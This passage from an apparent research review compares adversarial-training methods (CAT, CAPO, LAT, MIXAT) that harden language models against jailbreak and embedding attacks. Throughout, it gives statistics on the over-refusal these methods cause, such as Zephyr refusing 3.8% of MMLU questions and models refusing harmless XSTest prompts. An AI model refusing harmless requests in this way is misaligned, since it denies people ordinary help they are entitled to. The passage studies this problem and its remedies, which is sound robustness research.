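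CAT uses the same kind of data. The runs in *MIXAT* also test the explanation, although the paper does not point this out. PAP-AT trains only on harmful requests that another model has rewritten persuasively, so the model is never trained to refuse a blunt command. Every model trained this way scored above 70% on XSTest, and three scored above 90%. However, PAP-AT also lacks an embedding attack, which could explain the high scores instead.

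Dékány and colleagues separated the two possible causes on Zephyr by varying the share of batches in which MIXAT attacks rewritten requests instead of plain ones. With no rewritten requests, which amounts to CAT with a shorter schedule, the model answered 45.6% of XSTest. With only rewritten requests, it answered 93.6%, even though the embedding attack was applied throughout. The scores in between showed no clear trend. Each figure comes from one run, but the 48-point gap is nearly four times the standard deviation of 12.8 across the repeated runs. Plain harmful commands in the training data therefore appear to cause most of the over-refusal on Zephyr, and shifting embeddings does not appear to cause it on its own. Length may matter as well as grammar, because rewritten requests are much longer than plain ones.

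The fixed refusal sentence probably increases refusals of harmless requests. CAT's toward loss rewards "Sorry, I can't do that" for every harmful request, so the model can lower this loss by making "Sorry" a more likely first word for all requests, including harmless ones. A refusal that mentioned the particular request would have to depend on its content. Sheshadri and colleagues used varied refusals, and their embedding-trained Llama 2 answered 94.4% of harmless requests written in a style similar to their harmful ones, compared with 97.6% before training. They also changed the data and the test, so this is only weak evidence that varied refusals help. No experiment has replaced the fixed sentence with varied ones while keeping the rest of CAT the same.

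### How benchmarks missed the refusals

Researchers usually run MMLU and ARC without the chat template that normally surrounds a user's message, although both attacks and real users' harmless questions go through it. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can therefore refuse nearly everything in chat and still score well on a benchmark.

The scoring hides refusals too. ARC compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, so the model never has to write one. A model that gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.96, the correct option 0.02 and each other option less than 0.02 would almost always refuse in chat, but ARC would still score the question as correct.

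To see what happens in chat, Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions to each model with the template on and counted the refusals:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 20 | 2 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 20 | not tested | not tested |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 217 | not tested | 308 |

Zephyr refused 3.8% of these exam questions after CAT and 5.4% after R2D2. Because most requests to a chatbot are harmless, even low rates like these can add up to many mistaken refusals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model refuses 3.8% of the others, it refuses about 38 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives.

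The refusal counts also support the point about grammar. The CAT version of Phi-3-mini refused 35% of the Harmless set, which consists of commands, but only 0.35% of the MMLU questions. Zephyr refused almost none of the commands but over 200 of the questions. Grammar alone cannot explain Zephyr's refusals, and the paper offers no other explanation.

Running the usual benchmarks with the template on helps in some cases. In the audit, which did this for several models, R2D2 appeared to lower Zephyr's MMLU score by 0.1 points without the template and by 7.8 points with it. But the CAT version of Llama 3 8B scored 59.9% with the template, higher than the original model's 57.6%, although it refused more than half of XSTest. Even with the template on, a test that only compares probabilities can miss refusals, so the model has to write an answer and a person or program has to check whether it is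 a refusal.

### Radius and β

A developer can trade usefulness for robustness by changing two settings, the attack radius ε and, in CAPO, the constant β. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of both. These versions ranged from very robust but useless to less robust but slightly more useful than the original.

Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.01 raises CAPO's target margin from 2 nats to 50. Because the loss covers only harmful requests, a model can meet such a large target by refusing more requests of every kind. This may explain why MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing as β approached zero.

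The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the radius ε. According to the main text, a larger ε makes the model more robust and less useful. According to the appendix, raising ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 reduced the loss on the harmful target under GCG from about 14.9 to nearly 0, which would make the model easier to attack, and raised the MMLU score from 0 to about 0.39.

The main text is almost certainly right about the direction of the effect. Training without an attack is the same as setting ε to zero, and the Gemma model trained that way lost 0.1 points on MMLU and gained almost no robustness. If the appendix were correct, it should have been the most robust and least capable Gemma model.

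Swapping the appendix's two endpoints doesn't fix the problem. A radius of 0.1 would then correspond to an MMLU score of 0, but the main CAPO version of Gemma used that radius and scored 37.5%. The main text mentions radii up to 0.3, so the model that scored 0 may have been trained with a larger radius than the appendix gives. Readers can rely on the direction of the trend but not on the appendix's values for ε.

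### Comparing the remedies

None of these studies varied the amount of harmless data while keeping everything else fixed, so they don't show directly whether adding more would help. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. CAT used seven harmless examples for every harmful one and CAPO used none, yet on Phi-3-mini the CAPO model answered 90% of the Harmless set and the CAT model 65%. UltraChat contains ordinary conversations, and training on them seems to teach the model little about innocent requests that look suspicious. Adding harmless commands written in HarmBench's style would address the problem more directly.

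Fine-tuning on UltraChat may lower answer quality. The Zephyr models trained with CAT, PAP-AT, DualAT, MIXAT and one version of LAT all used UltraChat for ordinary fine-tuning. They scored between 53.7 and 55.5 on MT-Bench, whatever attack they were trained against, while the original model scored 61.4. The PAP-AT model refused very little, so refusals can't explain its low score. More likely, these models learned to imitate UltraChat's answers, which were cut off at 256 tokens and worse than their own. UltraChat can't be the only cause, because CAPO, which didn't use it, lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score as much as CAT did.

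A KL penalty avoids the imitation by keeping the model's answers to harmless requests close to its original ones. The audit's two LAT versions of Zephyr allow a direct comparison:

| LAT on Zephyr-7B | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.9% | 54.4 | 38.4% | 52.5% |
| KL penalty | 55.4% | 62.1 | 93.2% | 97.5% |

The penalty kept these three usefulness scores close to the original model's, but ARC-Easy still fell from 81.0% to 50.3%, and the model stayed almost as vulnerable as before. The trade-off was better on larger models. Qwen2.5 14B trained using LAT with a KL penalty had fewer refusals, better MT-Bench answers and a lower ALO-ASR than with CAT, but lost 3.8 points on MMLU. The released LAT version of Llama 3 8B also beat CAT on all three measures, but scored 6.6 points lower than CAT on ARC-Easy.

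Sheshadri and colleagues reported almost no side effects for LAT on Llama 3. In their tests, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, MT-Bench fell from 0.839 to 0.829, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But the model they released answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Their own harmless requests were evidently too easy to reveal these refusals, as was the Harmless set in the tests of Zephyr.

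CAPO's preference loss reduced refusals on Phi-3-mini but otherwise had no consistent advantage over CAT. CAPO's MT-Bench score was 0.14 points higher than CAT's on Phi-3-mini and 0.06 lower on Gemma, and its MMLU score was slightly lower on both. ER-CAT raised the win rate on only two of six models.

Shorter training reduces the loss of knowledge and answer quality. When Dékány and colleagues cut CAT on Zephyr from five passes through the harmful data to two, MMLU rose from 54.5% to 56.2%, matching the original model, and MT-Bench rose from 53.7 to 57.4. XSTest scores did not improve. The two-pass version also matched MIXAT on both ARC tests, so MIXAT's advantage over CAT on knowledge tests probably comes from its shorter schedule rather than its attack.

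A developer can also weaken the training afterwards, by multiplying the product AB that LoRA adds to each original weight matrix $W_0$ by a factor λ:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. For MIXAT on Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the models began to refuse too much. CAT needed a larger λ for the same protection. Changing λ requires no further training, so a developer can try many values and only has to test each one.

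None of these studies produced a robust model that kept its knowledge, its answer quality and its willingness to answer harmless requests. The closest was the version of Zephyr trained only on rewritten requests with shifted embeddings. It scored 56.3% on MMLU, as good as the original, and answered 93.6% of XSTest. At least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 100%. However, it gave harmful answers to 7.5% of plain harmful requests, and its MT-Bench score of 55.8 was well below the original's 61.4. Replacing the UltraChat loss with a KL penalty might close the MT-Bench gap, but Dékány and colleagues did not try this, and they trained only one small model this way.
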